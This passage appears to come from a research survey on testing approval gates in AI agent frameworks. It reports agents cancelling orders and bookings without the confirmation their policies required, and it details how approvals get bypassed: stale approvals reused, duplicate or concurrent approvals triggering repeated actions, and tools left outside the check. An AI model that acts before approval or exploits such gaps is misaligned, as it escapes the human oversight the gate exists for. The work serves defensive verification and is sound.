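A framework that saves its progress has to decide what to do about actions that took effect before the interruption. *Resume Means Resume* proposes six properties:

- **Continuation.** The run carries on from the state that the framework last saved.
- **Single effects.** No action takes effect twice in the same branch.
- **Forks.** If a user deliberately returns to an earlier approval question and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
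- **Validity.** The framework refuses to save a state that breaks its own format.
- **Single use.** A question accepts one answer, and a repeat of that answer causes no further action.
- **Predictable recovery.** Two recoveries from identical saved records make the same choice about what to redo.

A framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six, so Khan added a requirement that a run must eventually finish.

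Khan wrote the properties in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing every step a system may take, so that a program can check all the states those steps can reach. A small model with three tasks and one approval has 59 states, and a larger one with ten tasks has 7.4 million. Both satisfy all six properties. Khan then added faults one at a time, based on problems in real frameworks, and the checker found violations within four to six steps. These checks show that the properties are compatible and precise enough to test, but not that any framework satisfies them.

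The rules on forks and single use can conflict. Suppose a user has approved a payment, and the framework then receives the same approval again. The framework must do nothing if the network delivered the message twice, but it must pay again if the user deliberately went back to make a second payment in a new branch. If the messages are identical in both cases, the framework can't tell the cases apart, and any fixed response is wrong in one of them. A random choice would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A framework can follow both rules only if its messages distinguish a retry from a deliberate fork.

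### Five frameworks, five patterns of behaviour

Khan tested five frameworks, again with scripted functions, and no two behaved alike. The table shows three of the main differences.

| Framework | Completed work after a resume | Invalid saved state | A repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Not repeated after an approval pause, but repeated after a crash | Saved without warning | No effect if it arrives after the run has finished |
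| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Depends on the method; one repeats part of a step, as documented | Rejected | No effect |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated | Not tested | Not tested |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Not repeated, but some runs cannot resume | Rejected | Rejected |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Not repeated | Rejected | Has no approval question to answer |

The result closest to a lifecycle bypass is a fault in how LangGraph handles forks. When a user approved an action, then returned to the same question and answered "no", LangGraph still used the earlier "yes". It saved the second answer but never read it. Khan found this fault in all five LangGraph releases tested. It also appeared in all 80 runs with a Claude model operating the agent, as expected of a fault in the framework.

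Khan wrote a small model of the rule LangGraph seemed to follow and used it to predict the outcomes of four new sequences. Running the sequences confirmed all four predictions. Automata learning could probably find this fault too, since the sequence that triggers it is short and always gives the same result.

LangGraph resumes differently after an approval pause than after a crash. After an approval pause, it does not repeat completed steps, but it restarts the step that contained the approval question. The July study therefore found that an action placed before the question in the same step ran twice. After a crash, LangGraph also repeated a task whose result it had already saved. Khan killed a two-task program after each of its five save operations, and completed work ran again in all four cases where the program had not yet finished.

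According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a checkpoint resumes a run "without re-running completed work". In the test, the first step added 1 to a counter and the second added 10. The program failed during the second step, and CrewAI restored the run and repeated both steps. The counter still ended at 11, the correct total, because CrewAI had reset it to its initial value. Only a log kept outside the framework showed that the first step had run twice. If that step had charged a credit card, the customer would have been charged twice, and CrewAI's own records would have looked correct.

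After a crash in the middle of a step, the framework pydantic-graph could not read the file it had saved, so it avoided duplicates only because the run never continued. Its next major version removes the saving feature.

Three of the frameworks can save a run that is waiting for a person to answer. When Khan killed the program during the wait, all three kept the question open and ran the approved action once. DBOS, an engine similar to Temporal, passed all of Khan's tests of repeated work, forks and repeated answers, but it took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval.

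### One approval, sixteen actions

LangGraph ignored a repeated approval if the run had already finished. But when two copies of the program approved the same pending action at the same moment, as might happen if a web server retried a request, the action ran twice in all ten trials and neither copy reported an error.

Khan repeated the test with up to 16 copies and two kinds of database. Across 400 trials, the action ran 2,628 times instead of the intended 400. With 16 simultaneous answers, it ran 16 times in every trial. Two copies on separate machines also produced duplicates in all ten trials of a slower action. LangGraph's saved record showed only one branch afterwards, so the duplicates were again visible only in an outside log.

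LangGraph can act on several answers to the same question because it checks that the question is still open, runs the action, and makes the answer permanent only when the step ends. It accepts any other answer that arrives in between. This gap lasts about as long as the action. When the action took two seconds, four answers spread over as much as one second all took effect.

Automata learning would normally miss this fault, because a learner waits for a reply to each input before sending the next. Khan's TLA+ model also missed it, because using an answer and closing the question were a single step in the model, so a second answer could never arrive between them. Khan had to write a companion model that separated the two steps to reproduce the pattern of violations seen in the test.

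The test covered only LangGraph, so the results don't show whether the other frameworks have the same gap.

### Did anyone promise these guarantees?

A framework developer could object that Khan tested the software for guarantees nobody had made. Frameworks run branches in parallel to save time, and a developer who attaches a gate to one branch may want the others to continue.

Khan concedes in *Stop Means Stop* that the contract is implied. He claims only a mismatch between what users are led to expect and what they get, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which gaps are bugs. The evidence for the expectation comes partly from LangGraph's documentation, which describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". This suggests that the whole workflow pauses. Khan also argues that the contract does not require unrelated branches to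 wait for each other. Someone who requires approval for a refund expects only that no refund will happen before they agree.

The documentation supports the expectation that a pause stops the whole run. The refund example is weaker evidence, because a refund placed behind the gate waited in every random workflow. The thirteen public bug reports that Khan collected are also weak evidence. Six describe repeated work after a resume and two describe failed cancellations. The other five concern several approval questions open at once, and none mentions an action that ran while the user was deciding. Users may not notice such actions, but the reports don't show that they expected a pause to prevent them.

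The August study deals with the objection more carefully by counting a result as a violation only if the framework contradicts its own documentation or silently saves a corrupt state. If the documentation states a weaker guarantee, the result is a "documented divergence", and if it states none, Khan reports the behaviour without calling it a violation. Under this rule, CrewAI's checkpoint feature is in violation because it breaks a documented guarantee, while an older CrewAI feature that also repeats work is not, because its documentation gives no guarantee on this point. The July study lists LangGraph's restart of a half-finished step as a violation, but under the August rule it would probably be a documented divergence, since LangGraph's documentation describes it.

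Another weakness is that both studies depend on one person. Khan chose the requirements, wrote the tests and interpreted the results, and also distributes two repairs for the faults, SoundGate and REMIT. *Resume Means Resume* discloses that one results file, supposedly from a second machine, was a copy of the first machine's file with the host name changed. Khan has since added an automatic check for such copies. The study's code was still private when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not easily repeat the tests.

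Other evidence makes the main results more credible. Other people had already publicly reported several of the faults, including LangGraph's reuse of an old answer and CrewAI's repeated steps. Several developers have also reproduced a related LangGraph fault that Khan reported, in which a badly timed crash can cause completed work to run again. Khan changed eight lines of LangGraph's code that were supposed to control the results, and each change altered a test's outcome, which suggests that the tests measure what they are meant to measure. The results on simultaneous approvals are most in need of an independent repeat because they have no comparable outside confirmation.

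### Requirements taken from protocol texts

Agent protocols, unlike harnesses, have published specifications. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) takes some of its requirements from them. It covers five protocols, including MCP, A2A (which lets agents delegate tasks to one another) and the Agent Client Protocol (which connects code editors to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI).

Their method has four steps:

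1. They extract each rule from the specification and record whether the text says "must", "should" or "may", or leaves the matter open. MCP's documents yielded 37 rules.
2. They translate the rules into a TLA+ model that keeps the protocol's own steps separate from chance events and from an attacker's actions.
3. A model checker tests the model against eleven security principles, such as explicit consent for sensitive operations and the cancellation of credentials when a session closes.
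4. If the model breaks a principle, they replay the offending sequence on real software.

The model checker found 33 violations across the five protocols. Zheng and Zhang wrote most of the principles themselves, so not every violation is a case of software breaking a standard. They label each requirement to show the difference. MCP's specification requires servers to clean up the output of tools, and the official software did not, so it broke the standard. A2A's specification sets no limit on the powers that one agent may pass to another, so a violation there is a gap in the design. MCP only recommends asking the user for consent, so a harness could skip the question and still conform.

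Zheng and Zhang also sort the violations by cause. The specification may be too weak, the software may break it, or both may be true. They label a violation "model-fail" if it is a false alarm caused by an unsupported assumption in their own model, and "ambiguity-fail" if it is doubtful because the text allows more than one reading. A model-fail resembles the errors that a faulty mapper causes in automata learning. A tester who builds a model of a harness by hand would also need the model-fail category.

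Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on the official software for two of the protocols and report confirming violations there. They are withholding the details until vendors have had time to respond, so readers cannot yet tell how many of the 33 violations are exploitable. The models had only two or three agents, and a larger system could violate principles that these models satisfied.

Zheng and Zhang tested 21 properties of combined protocols, and 20 failed in their models. None of these failures would have appeared in a model of one protocol alone. This is their most relevant result for approval gates, because a program that connects two protocols can route an action through the one that doesn't require consent. OpenClaw's second route to its approval function, described in the previous section, was a similar fault inside a single product.

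### Searching for bugs without a contract

A contract takes time to write and covers only the behaviour its author thought of. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses language models to work out the expected behaviour of LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI from their documentation and source code. One model writes tests with valid but unusual inputs and adds a check on the result, for instance that storing the same fact twice leaves only one copy. When a test fails, a second model reads the documentation and code, runs further experiments and decides whether the framework or the test is at fault. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four separate sessions of the second model agree.

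The tool found 40 previously unknown bugs. Developers have confirmed 30 and fixed 26. In 32 of the 40, the framework gave a wrong result without reporting an error. Four existing test generators, run on the same frameworks with their usual checks, reported no bugs.

Long and colleagues evaluated the second model, LogicHunter's judge, on 1,000 failed tests, of which people had identified 28 as real bugs. About 91% of the failures it called bugs were real, and it found 72% of the real bugs. A newer model that read the documentation but could not run code or look anything up was right only 29% of the time. The judge recognised 61% of a separate set of 31 bugs that developers had already fixed. It therefore filters out false alarms well but misses many real bugs.

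Eight of the bugs were in the parts that control workflows and report events, where they could interrupt a run or leave its records inconsistent. None of the published results concerns an approval gate. The tests covered LangChain's core library, which does not include LangGraph, and Long and colleagues say that their method is better suited to testing single functions than to finding faults that require several functions to interact. A lifecycle bypass usually requires such an interaction.

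## What has automata learning been applied to in AI agents so far?

Khan, like Zheng and Zhang, wrote models of agent software by hand. Active learning could instead build a model of a harness's permission logic by sending events to the running harness and recording when it asks for approval. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Six searches of the preprint archive arXiv on 6 December 2026 found none, but they did not cover the wider web, and a company may have done this without publishing it. Menaged and colleagues tested language-model agents that chose their own queries, but those agents were learning artificial machines.

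Researchers have learned state machines from AI agents, mostly in 2026, but for purposes other than testing permission checks. Almost all of this work is passive, meaning that it learns from recorded runs, and the models describe what an agent tends to do, such as which tool it uses after an error. Studies define a state differently, and the definition largely determines whether a skipped permission check could appear in the model.

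### States that lead to similar futures

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) learned models of an agent that does penetration testing, the authorised probing of computers for weaknesses. They ran the agent 20 times on each of 12 practice machines, with at most 20 turns per run.

An agent rarely types the same command twice, so a learner can't use the raw logs. A language model therefore reads all the runs for a task and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results. It merges categories that mean the same thing, then gives each step one label for the action and one for the result. This resembles a mapper's work, except that it happens after the runs are over.

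An algorithm called Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, then builds the model:

1. It arranges the labelled runs in a tree, where runs that begin the same way share a branch. Each node records how many runs passed through it and where they went next.
2. It compares nodes that have the same label. If the runs continued from both nodes in similar proportions, and the same holds further down the tree, it merges them.
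3. It converts the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others.

To decide what counts as similar, Alergia uses a statistical test. Suppose *n*₁ runs passed through one node and *f*₁ of them took a particular next step, with *n*₂ and *f*₂ for the other node. The proportions are similar enough to merge if

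|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂)

The user chooses α, and a smaller value causes more merging. With α = 0.05 and ten runs through each node, the right-hand side is about 0.86. Alergia could then merge two nodes even if the agent took the step in one of the ten runs through the first node and nine of the ten through the second. With 1,000 runs through each node, the right-hand side falls to 0.086.

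Twenty runs per task are too few to separate states with the same label unless the agent behaves very differently in them. If a harness skipped an approval in one run out of ten from one node and never from another with the same label, Alergia would probably merge the two. The chain would show a 5% chance of a skipped approval, but not the earlier events that caused it.

The learned chains, which had 41 and 57 states for two of the tasks, contained useful information about the agent. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to suggest each next step to a much smaller language model, the smaller model succeeded in 23 of 60 attempts, up from 1 in 60. But the chains' labels describe the agent's commands and their results, not the harness's decisions about whether to run those commands.

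### One state for each kind of step

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, used a simpler rule. Two points in the logs belong to the same state if the agent has just done the same kind of thing, such as searching or editing. An agent with 24 kinds of activity therefore has 25 states, one for each kind and one for the start.

The method was applied to twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 runs, which cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and other tasks. The runs included both successes and failures. The state machines had 7 to 43 states and took at most 110 milliseconds to build.

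Cho and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which runs had failed, using features such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. The table gives results for five of the datasets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For ATBench, "failed" means unsafe.

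| Dataset | Agent's task | Runs | States | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop use | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |

Only part of these scores comes from the state machine. On SWE-agent, a classifier that used a full set of ordinary statistics about each run reached 0.793, while the same kind of classifier with the machine's features reached 0.813. A simple monitor of SWE-agent's runs in progress raised its alarm about a third of the way through a run and scored 0.904 on F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. Flagging every run would have scored higher, at 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed.

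*Taxi* (2026) also supports the choice of such a short memory. It presents state machines for four agents that examine code for vulnerabilities, with states for 29 kinds of behaviour. Knowing an agent's current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about its next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and knowing the previous behaviour as well reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. One step of memory is therefore almost enough to describe these agents' usual behaviour. However, these figures are averages, and a fault in one run out of a thousand would barely change them.

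One step of memory is too little for permission checks. In the earlier file server example, the rule would create a single "just logged out" state, whether or not a second session was still open. The machine could show that a read after a logout sometimes returns the file, but not that this happens only after two logins.

Cho and colleagues also altered real runs to see whether their machines would reject them. Across the eight datasets tested, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of runs with shuffled steps, but only 61% to 98% of runs with a single step deleted, depending on the dataset. Deleting a step, which has the same effect on a run as skipping a check, was the hardest change to detect.

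On tau2-bench, a single state machine built from the runs of four language models could replay new runs from each of them. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness shapes the order of steps more than the model does. Because that machine was built from all four models' runs, a better test is to build a machine from one model's runs and replay another's on it. Machines built this way could follow 96% to 99% of the steps on average. The four models also had the same tasks, tools and instructions, so the result doesn't show which of these produced the common structure.

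### Steps that every successful run passes through

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) presents the method closest to checking an approval gate. The method learns from two to ten successful runs of an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A state is a screenshot, and a language model helps decide whether two slightly different screenshots show the same thing.

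After merging the runs into one graph, the method looks for dominators. State *d* dominates state *s* if every path from the start to *s* goes through *d*. A loading screen that appears in only some runs is optional, but a main window that appears in every run is essential. A new run passes if it contains the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state.

In the experiment, the method used three successful runs to classify 25 others as passing or failing, all correctly, while the agent's own reports of success were right 82.2% of the time. The test was small, and the product bugs all came from one artificial fault, a missing extension in a code editor. The method was less accurate at explaining failures. It attributed eight of eleven product bugs and one of three agent mistakes to the right cause.

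Sharma and colleagues suggest that dominators could capture approval gates in automated business processes. An approval that precedes every payment in the logs would be a dominator, and the method would flag a later run that contained no approval. It could still miss a lifecycle bypass, because it allows extra steps between the essential ones. In the imaginary approval gate, the method would accept the sequence "propose, approve, run, cancel, propose, run" because it contains "propose, approve, run" in order, even though the second call had no approval.

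### Estimating risk and reliability

Two other projects also learn Markov chains, but people define more of each state's meaning. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. Each state is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions that an expert chooses. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.

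Each chain was learned from 30 runs. In simulated household tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs without the monitor. When the monitor warned the agent and let it try again, unsafe runs fell to 14.07% and completed tasks fell from 59.38% to 47.74%. When the monitor instead stopped the agent at the same threshold, unsafe runs fell to 2.60% and completed tasks fell to 10.42%.

The monitor is useful only if the experts ask the right questions. Using a chain means assuming that the next step depends only on the current state, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out part of the history can make the estimates wrong. For the imaginary gate, the experts would need to ask whether an old approval was still in force, but anyone who thought to ask that would already suspect the flaw.

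TraceToChain, which other papers call Trace2Chain, measures agents' reliability and does not monitor them as they run. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) group similar steps into states and add two final states, success and failure. The resulting chain of states gives the probability that an agent will succeed within any chosen number of steps. They tested the method on simulated runs of seven agent systems, fitting each chain to half of the runs. The predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of the actual rates in the other half. They have not yet tested it on raw runs from the standard agent benchmarks.

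### Using a learned graph to generate tests

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, a tool that goes beyond recorded logs by testing customer-service agents through their chat window alone. The paper is the closest published work to a search for skipped approvals.

AgentEval first holds 12 to 16 conversations with an agent. A language model labels each of the agent's replies with an activity, such as asking for confirmation or reporting that a cancellation is complete. The activities become the states of a graph, and the connections record what the user said in between. AgentEval then goes through the states and writes up to 50 tests that disturb the conversation near them, for example by withdrawing a request just before the agent acts on it. A second language model judges whether the agent behaved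 correctly in each test.

The researchers tried this on agents for an airline, a shop, a telephone company and a bank, repeating everything five times. They confirmed by hand that 43 runs of these tests exposed a real fault. In one, the shop's agent cancelled a $360.55 order before asking the customer to confirm. In another, the airline's agent cancelled an $8,872 booking as soon as the customer asked, without asking for confirmation. The customer withdrew the request in the next message, but the booking had already been cancelled.

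These are skipped confirmations, but not necessarily faults in a harness. The agents' written policies required the language model to ask first, and it didn't. AgentEval has access only to the conversation, so it can't distinguish a harness that lacks a confirmation check from a model that ignored its policy. It also can't detect a change that the agent makes but never mentions.

The graph itself helped a little. Tests aimed at its states covered 0.6 to 9.6 more distinct checks per agent than tests that a language model wrote from the conversations alone. For the telephone company, the gain was much smaller than the variation between repetitions.

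### Paths that no log contains

AgentEval's graph, like the models learned from logs, contains only what happened in the conversations it learned from. How many runs a passive learner needs depends on how rare the rarest step is. Cho and colleagues prove that if a machine has *r* transitions and each appears in at least a share *p* of independent runs, the learner will see all of them with probability 1 − δ after

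*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ)

runs. For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, with *p* = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in one run out of 10,000, it gives about 69,000. If nobody ever tries the sequence that leads to it, no number of runs is enough.

A passive learner could easily miss one feature of Claude Code in this way. In the source code from March 2026, Barbaste and colleagues found a counter that tracks permission refusals in each session and makes Claude Code go back to asking the user after a certain number. If no recorded session reached that number, the logs would contain no sign that refusals change how Claude Code handles later calls. The researchers found the counter by reading the code, which a tester of closed software cannot do.

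Cho and colleagues delete a transition seen only once unless it is the only way out of its state, so a single skipped approval in thousands of runs could disappear from the learned machine. ProbGuard's household model instead gives a small probability to transitions that nobody observed, as long as an expert considers them possible. That probability doesn't show whether the real software can take the step. If the expert had declared a tool call without approval impossible, the model would give it zero probability even if the logs contained one.

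An active learner could try the missing sequences. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues list active learning as future work, but as a way to model the agent's behaviour with fewer runs. Lin and colleagues rule it out for their purpose because a conversational agent does not answer the learner's queries. However, an output query only requires restarting the agent and sending it a chosen series of messages, which AgentEval can already do. Conformance tests could replace equivalence queries, as they did for TLS and SSH. A harness's permission logic should be easier to learn than a whole agent's behaviour, because a script can supply the tool calls and interpreting an approval or a cancellation does not require a language model.

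## What would agent frameworks have to provide?

To learn a harness's permission logic by experiment, a tester would need a complete reset, a scripted stand-in for the language model, a finite list of lifecycle events, a trustworthy record of side effects, and a written statement of what must never happen. Agent frameworks and protocols already offer parts of these. Vendors own the source code, so they can instead write down the state machine and verify it, or move the permission check outside the framework.

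### A complete reset

Each output query must start from the same state. LangGraph can keep saved runs in memory, in a file or on a database server, and *Resume Means Resume* found no difference between the three in its comparison tests. A tester could therefore keep the runs in memory, where they vanish when the program ends, for every test except those involving crashes or competing processes.

A query can leave behind more than saved runs. A tool that keeps running after a cancellation can act during the next query, and a harness may have stored permissions on disk. Tool servers also hold state. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server turn a slow tool call into a task that the harness, as the client, follows by its ID. The July 2026 revision dropped the request for a list of tasks because servers could not safely limit the list without sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tester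 who has lost an ID therefore can't ask the server whether the old task is still running. A complete reset would have to stop any work still running and confirm that it has stopped.

### A scripted stand-in for the model

A learner needs the same reply whenever it sends the same inputs, which a live language model doesn't guarantee. Khan's tests show that a script can replace the model even where the framework expects one. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, each step is a model's turn, so *Stop Means Stop* scripted the turn, including two tool calls made together. Li and colleagues did something similar with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so the approach also works on finished harnesses.

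Scripting doesn't seem to distort the results. Khan repeated two of the LangGraph tests with live Claude models, and every run matched the scripted result.

A fixed script is enough to test one planned sequence, but a learner chooses its inputs as it goes, so it needs a model stand-in that can propose any tool call on request. If a second model reviews the calls, as in Claude Code's auto mode, that model needs a stand-in too, so the tests don't measure how good the real reviewer's decisions are.

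### A finite list of lifecycle events

The Model Context Protocol's optional *Tasks* extension comes close to a published state machine. A task is always in one of five states: working, waiting for input, completed, failed or cancelled. The client can ask for its status, supply input or request cancellation. Once the client has answered a question, the server must never reuse that question's identifier and should ignore a second answer. LangGraph had no such safeguard when it acted on one approval sixteen times.

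The rules on cancellation are looser. A server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", and the task may still end as completed. The reported status can also lag behind the acknowledgement. A correct server can therefore give different answers to the same sequence of requests, which the basic learning algorithms can't handle. "Completed" also covers tool calls that returned an error, so a tester can't tell from the status whether a side effect occurred.

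The list covers a tool server's work but not the harness's permissions. Trusting a folder, changing the permission mode and resuming a session all happen outside MCP. Most harnesses define hook events, which are the nearest equivalent, but set no rules for their order.

### A record of side effects

Tests need a log kept outside the framework, because only Khan's separate log revealed the repeated actions in CrewAI and LangGraph. In a test with two competing machines, Khan kept the log and the arrival times on one server, so the result didn't depend on two clocks agreeing.

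MCP's July 2026 revision standardises the labels that let a developer trace a tool call from the harness to the tool server and on to any service the server calls. These traces would help a tester find the cause of a fault, but the software under test produces them, and it may not record an action that it runs by an unexpected route. For a trustworthy record, the tester needs a log kept by the receiving system, such as the mail server, or at a point that every side effect must pass through.

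### A written statement of what must never happen

*Resume Means Resume* found that none of the five frameworks it studied published its guarantees in a form that a program could check. Developers could partly fill this gap by adopting Khan's own guarantees about stopping and resuming.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) goes further by requiring that its official test suite cover any change to the protocol's visible behaviour before the change becomes final. An accompanying file must match every "must" and "should" to a test or explain why there is none. The official MCP libraries run the suite on their current code and publish the results, although the pass rates exclude disputed, pending and experimental tests. These tests show whether a library follows the protocol, but they can't show that a harness asked the user before sending a tool call, a step that MCP only recommends.

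### MCP moves state out of the connection

Before July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake in which they agreed on a protocol version and listed their features. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. Granados (2026) notes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that a request failed if the server handling it did not recognise the session.

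According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision removed the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's features, so any copy of a server can process it. The change affects a large amount of software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads of MCP libraries a month.

A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns a handle, such as the ID of a shopping basket, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. Questions to the user work in a similar way. Suppose a tool needs confirmation before it deletes three files:

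1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server replies with the question and, if it wishes, a token containing the state of the unfinished call.
3. The client gets the user's answer.
4. The client sends the original call again, with the answer and an exact copy of the token.

The server doesn't have to store anything while it waits.

Without the old handshake, the protocol imposes almost no message order that a faulty server could fail to enforce, which removes most of what a TLS-style test would look for. The remaining states belong to the application behind the protocol. A learner can reach them only if its mapper copies the right handles and tokens from earlier replies into later requests.

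Resetting becomes simpler in one respect, because an unfinished call may exist only in its token. But a client can copy a token and send it again. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* forbids clients from reading or changing the token, and requires servers to protect it against tampering if it affects permissions. It also recommends tying the token to one user, one request and a short period. The same user can still repeat the same request within that period. A server that needs single-use tokens must enforce this itself, so a repeated confirmation may be a flaw in one server and acceptable in another.

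A lost connection creates a similar problem, because the client must resend the interrupted request under a new ID even though the server may already have acted on it. Unless the server has its own way of detecting duplicates, the repeat looks like a second, deliberate request.

A tester who observes only MCP traffic can see a tool call leave the harness, but not whether the user approved it or which permission mode was active. A tool built into the harness may produce no MCP traffic at all.

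### Placing the check outside the framework

A vendor could avoid much of this work by building the permission check as a small, explicit state machine. *Stop Means Stop* argues that a framework running several branches at once has only three ways to treat an action in a branch parallel to an approval gate: let it run before the user decides, make every branch that acts wait behind the gate, or send the action to a separate check that holds it. A framework could include such a check itself, but Khan's SoundGate is a separate program so that it can serve several frameworks and doesn't depend on their internal scheduling.

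Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the run's name, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If this run has already received permission for the same action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
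5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. An approval belongs to one action in one run, so the leftover approval in the imaginary gate could not start a second call. If both calls were mistakenly given the same key, SoundGate would reject the second as a duplicate. Giving a retry a new key is a more dangerous mistake, because SoundGate then treats the retry as a new action and no longer prevents duplicates.

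Khan proved that, for every action submitted to a mathematical model of SoundGate, these rules uphold the study's four guarantees about stopping. One proof covers any number of runs and actions. A model checker also explored every order of events in smaller versions of the model, the largest with about 75 million states.

The evidence that the working program matches this model comes from tests. Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both and found no difference. When *n* tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that is one in four million, but the bound applies only to operations like those tested. Khan also compared all 14,580 possible steps in a version with two runs and two keys.

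This work exposed two faults in SoundGate, which was built to prevent lifecycle bypasses. One fault, found by random testing, was such a bypass. A tool could resubmit an action that was waiting for approval, this time marked as not needing approval, and SoundGate released it. The original request stayed open, so a later approval could release the same action again.

With SoundGate in place, none of 1,200 live LangGraph runs let an action through during an approval pause, compared with 215 without it. Khan also tested SoundGate on 20 simulated customer-service tasks in which every action received immediate approval. It released all 20 actions that changed data, with a typical delay of about a millisecond. Twenty tasks are too few to measure a small effect on the agent's success rate.

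### Complete mediation

All of SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, which means that every side effect passes through the check. The proofs assume this, so a deployment has to enforce it. *Stop Means Stop* describes several ways to do so.

| Method | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A wrapper around each tool | Tools the developer has wrapped | Tools the developer forgot |
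| A program that scans the source code | Direct calls that avoid the wrapper | Indirect calls and other people's code |
| Operating-system limits on network access | Traffic to anywhere except SoundGate | Files, shared memory and messages between local programs |
| Operating-system limits on files and local communication | Those remaining routes | Tools that gain extra privileges or exploit the operating system |

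The Python wrapper is 22 lines long, but Khan considers finding every tool in a real program to be most of the work. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it acts without permission and nobody notices, unless operating-system limits are also in place to make its first attempt fail with an error. In one test, an unwrapped tool could write a file, contact a local program and use shared memory until Khan applied the limits, which blocked all three.

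These limits suit the e-mails and payments in Khan's examples better than they suit coding agents, which constantly change files. The operating system can confine those changes to one folder, but it then permits any write inside that folder, whether or not SoundGate released it. Khan's scripted agents could also run without any other network access. But a live harness usually has to reach its language model, so the vendor would have to separate the tools from the rest of the harness.

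### REMIT and the limits of a check inside the framework

REMIT, Khan's other repair, handles resuming from inside the framework. It sits between LangGraph and the store where LangGraph saves its runs, and keeps its own ledger of side effects. Complete mediation is harder there because LangGraph may already have acted before it contacts the store.

Khan first tried to fix the problem of simultaneous approvals by blocking the second answer when LangGraph saved it, but the second process received an error only after its action had taken effect. Khan then moved the check to the point where LangGraph loads the paused run, and this worked. In all ten trials on each of two databases, and in ten more with the processes on separate machines, only one of the two competing processes ran the action.

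The repair is off by default because LangGraph uses the same function to resume a paused run and to inspect it. With the repair on, inspecting the run uses up the one chance to answer, unless the caller marks the request as an inspection. A framework that separated resuming from inspecting would be easier to repair and test.

Khan proved properties of REMIT's rules and of several functions that apply them. An automatic check confirms that the shipped recovery function matches the verified version line for line. *Resume Means Resume* relies on exhaustive tests of short sequences for the functions that prevent duplicates and reject invalid saved states. No proof covers the compiled program as a whole, and the Python code that connects it to LangGraph has had only a manual review.

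A proof can also succeed without establishing anything useful. Khan withdrew earlier proofs of two REMIT properties because the definitions made those properties automatically true. The new proofs come with deliberately faulty rules, which the verifier correctly rejects.

### Permits and hidden tools

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a check that denies actions by default. Each action is proposed, under evaluation, permitted, deferred or denied, and an action without a valid decision record counts as denied. The component that performs actions requires a signed permit tied to the exact action, the policy version and the state of the system. If an action changes after approval, its permit no longer matches, which addresses the kind of flaw found in OpenClaw.

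The evidence for Faramesh is weaker than its design. Fatmi, who developed it, ran the tests on one computer with an artificial set of tools. All 200 simulated timeouts and emergency stops led to a denial or deferral, and a million duplicate requests caused no double execution. But Fatmi also reports that 99.93% of attempts respected the permit rule in normal operation, which by the paper's definition means that about seven in 10,000 ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these cases to deliberate faults and malformed requests, but this is hard to reconcile with a separate table in which no attempt to bypass the check succeeded.

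A simpler measure is to remove forbidden tools from the list the model receives, as Hermes does for six tools when it starts a sub-agent. This reduces harmful requests but doesn't enforce anything by itself. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* excluded 117 of 1,000 Llama 3.3 runs because the model invented tool names, so the harness must also refuse calls to tools that are not on the list. Even then, a general tool such as a command line may be able to do what the removed tool did.

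### What learning can still check

For a vendor, writing the state machine first is the better choice because it settles which approvals should survive which events, which can't be determined through learning. It also takes little work for a check as small as SoundGate. Outside testers of a closed harness don't have this option, so learning remains useful for them.

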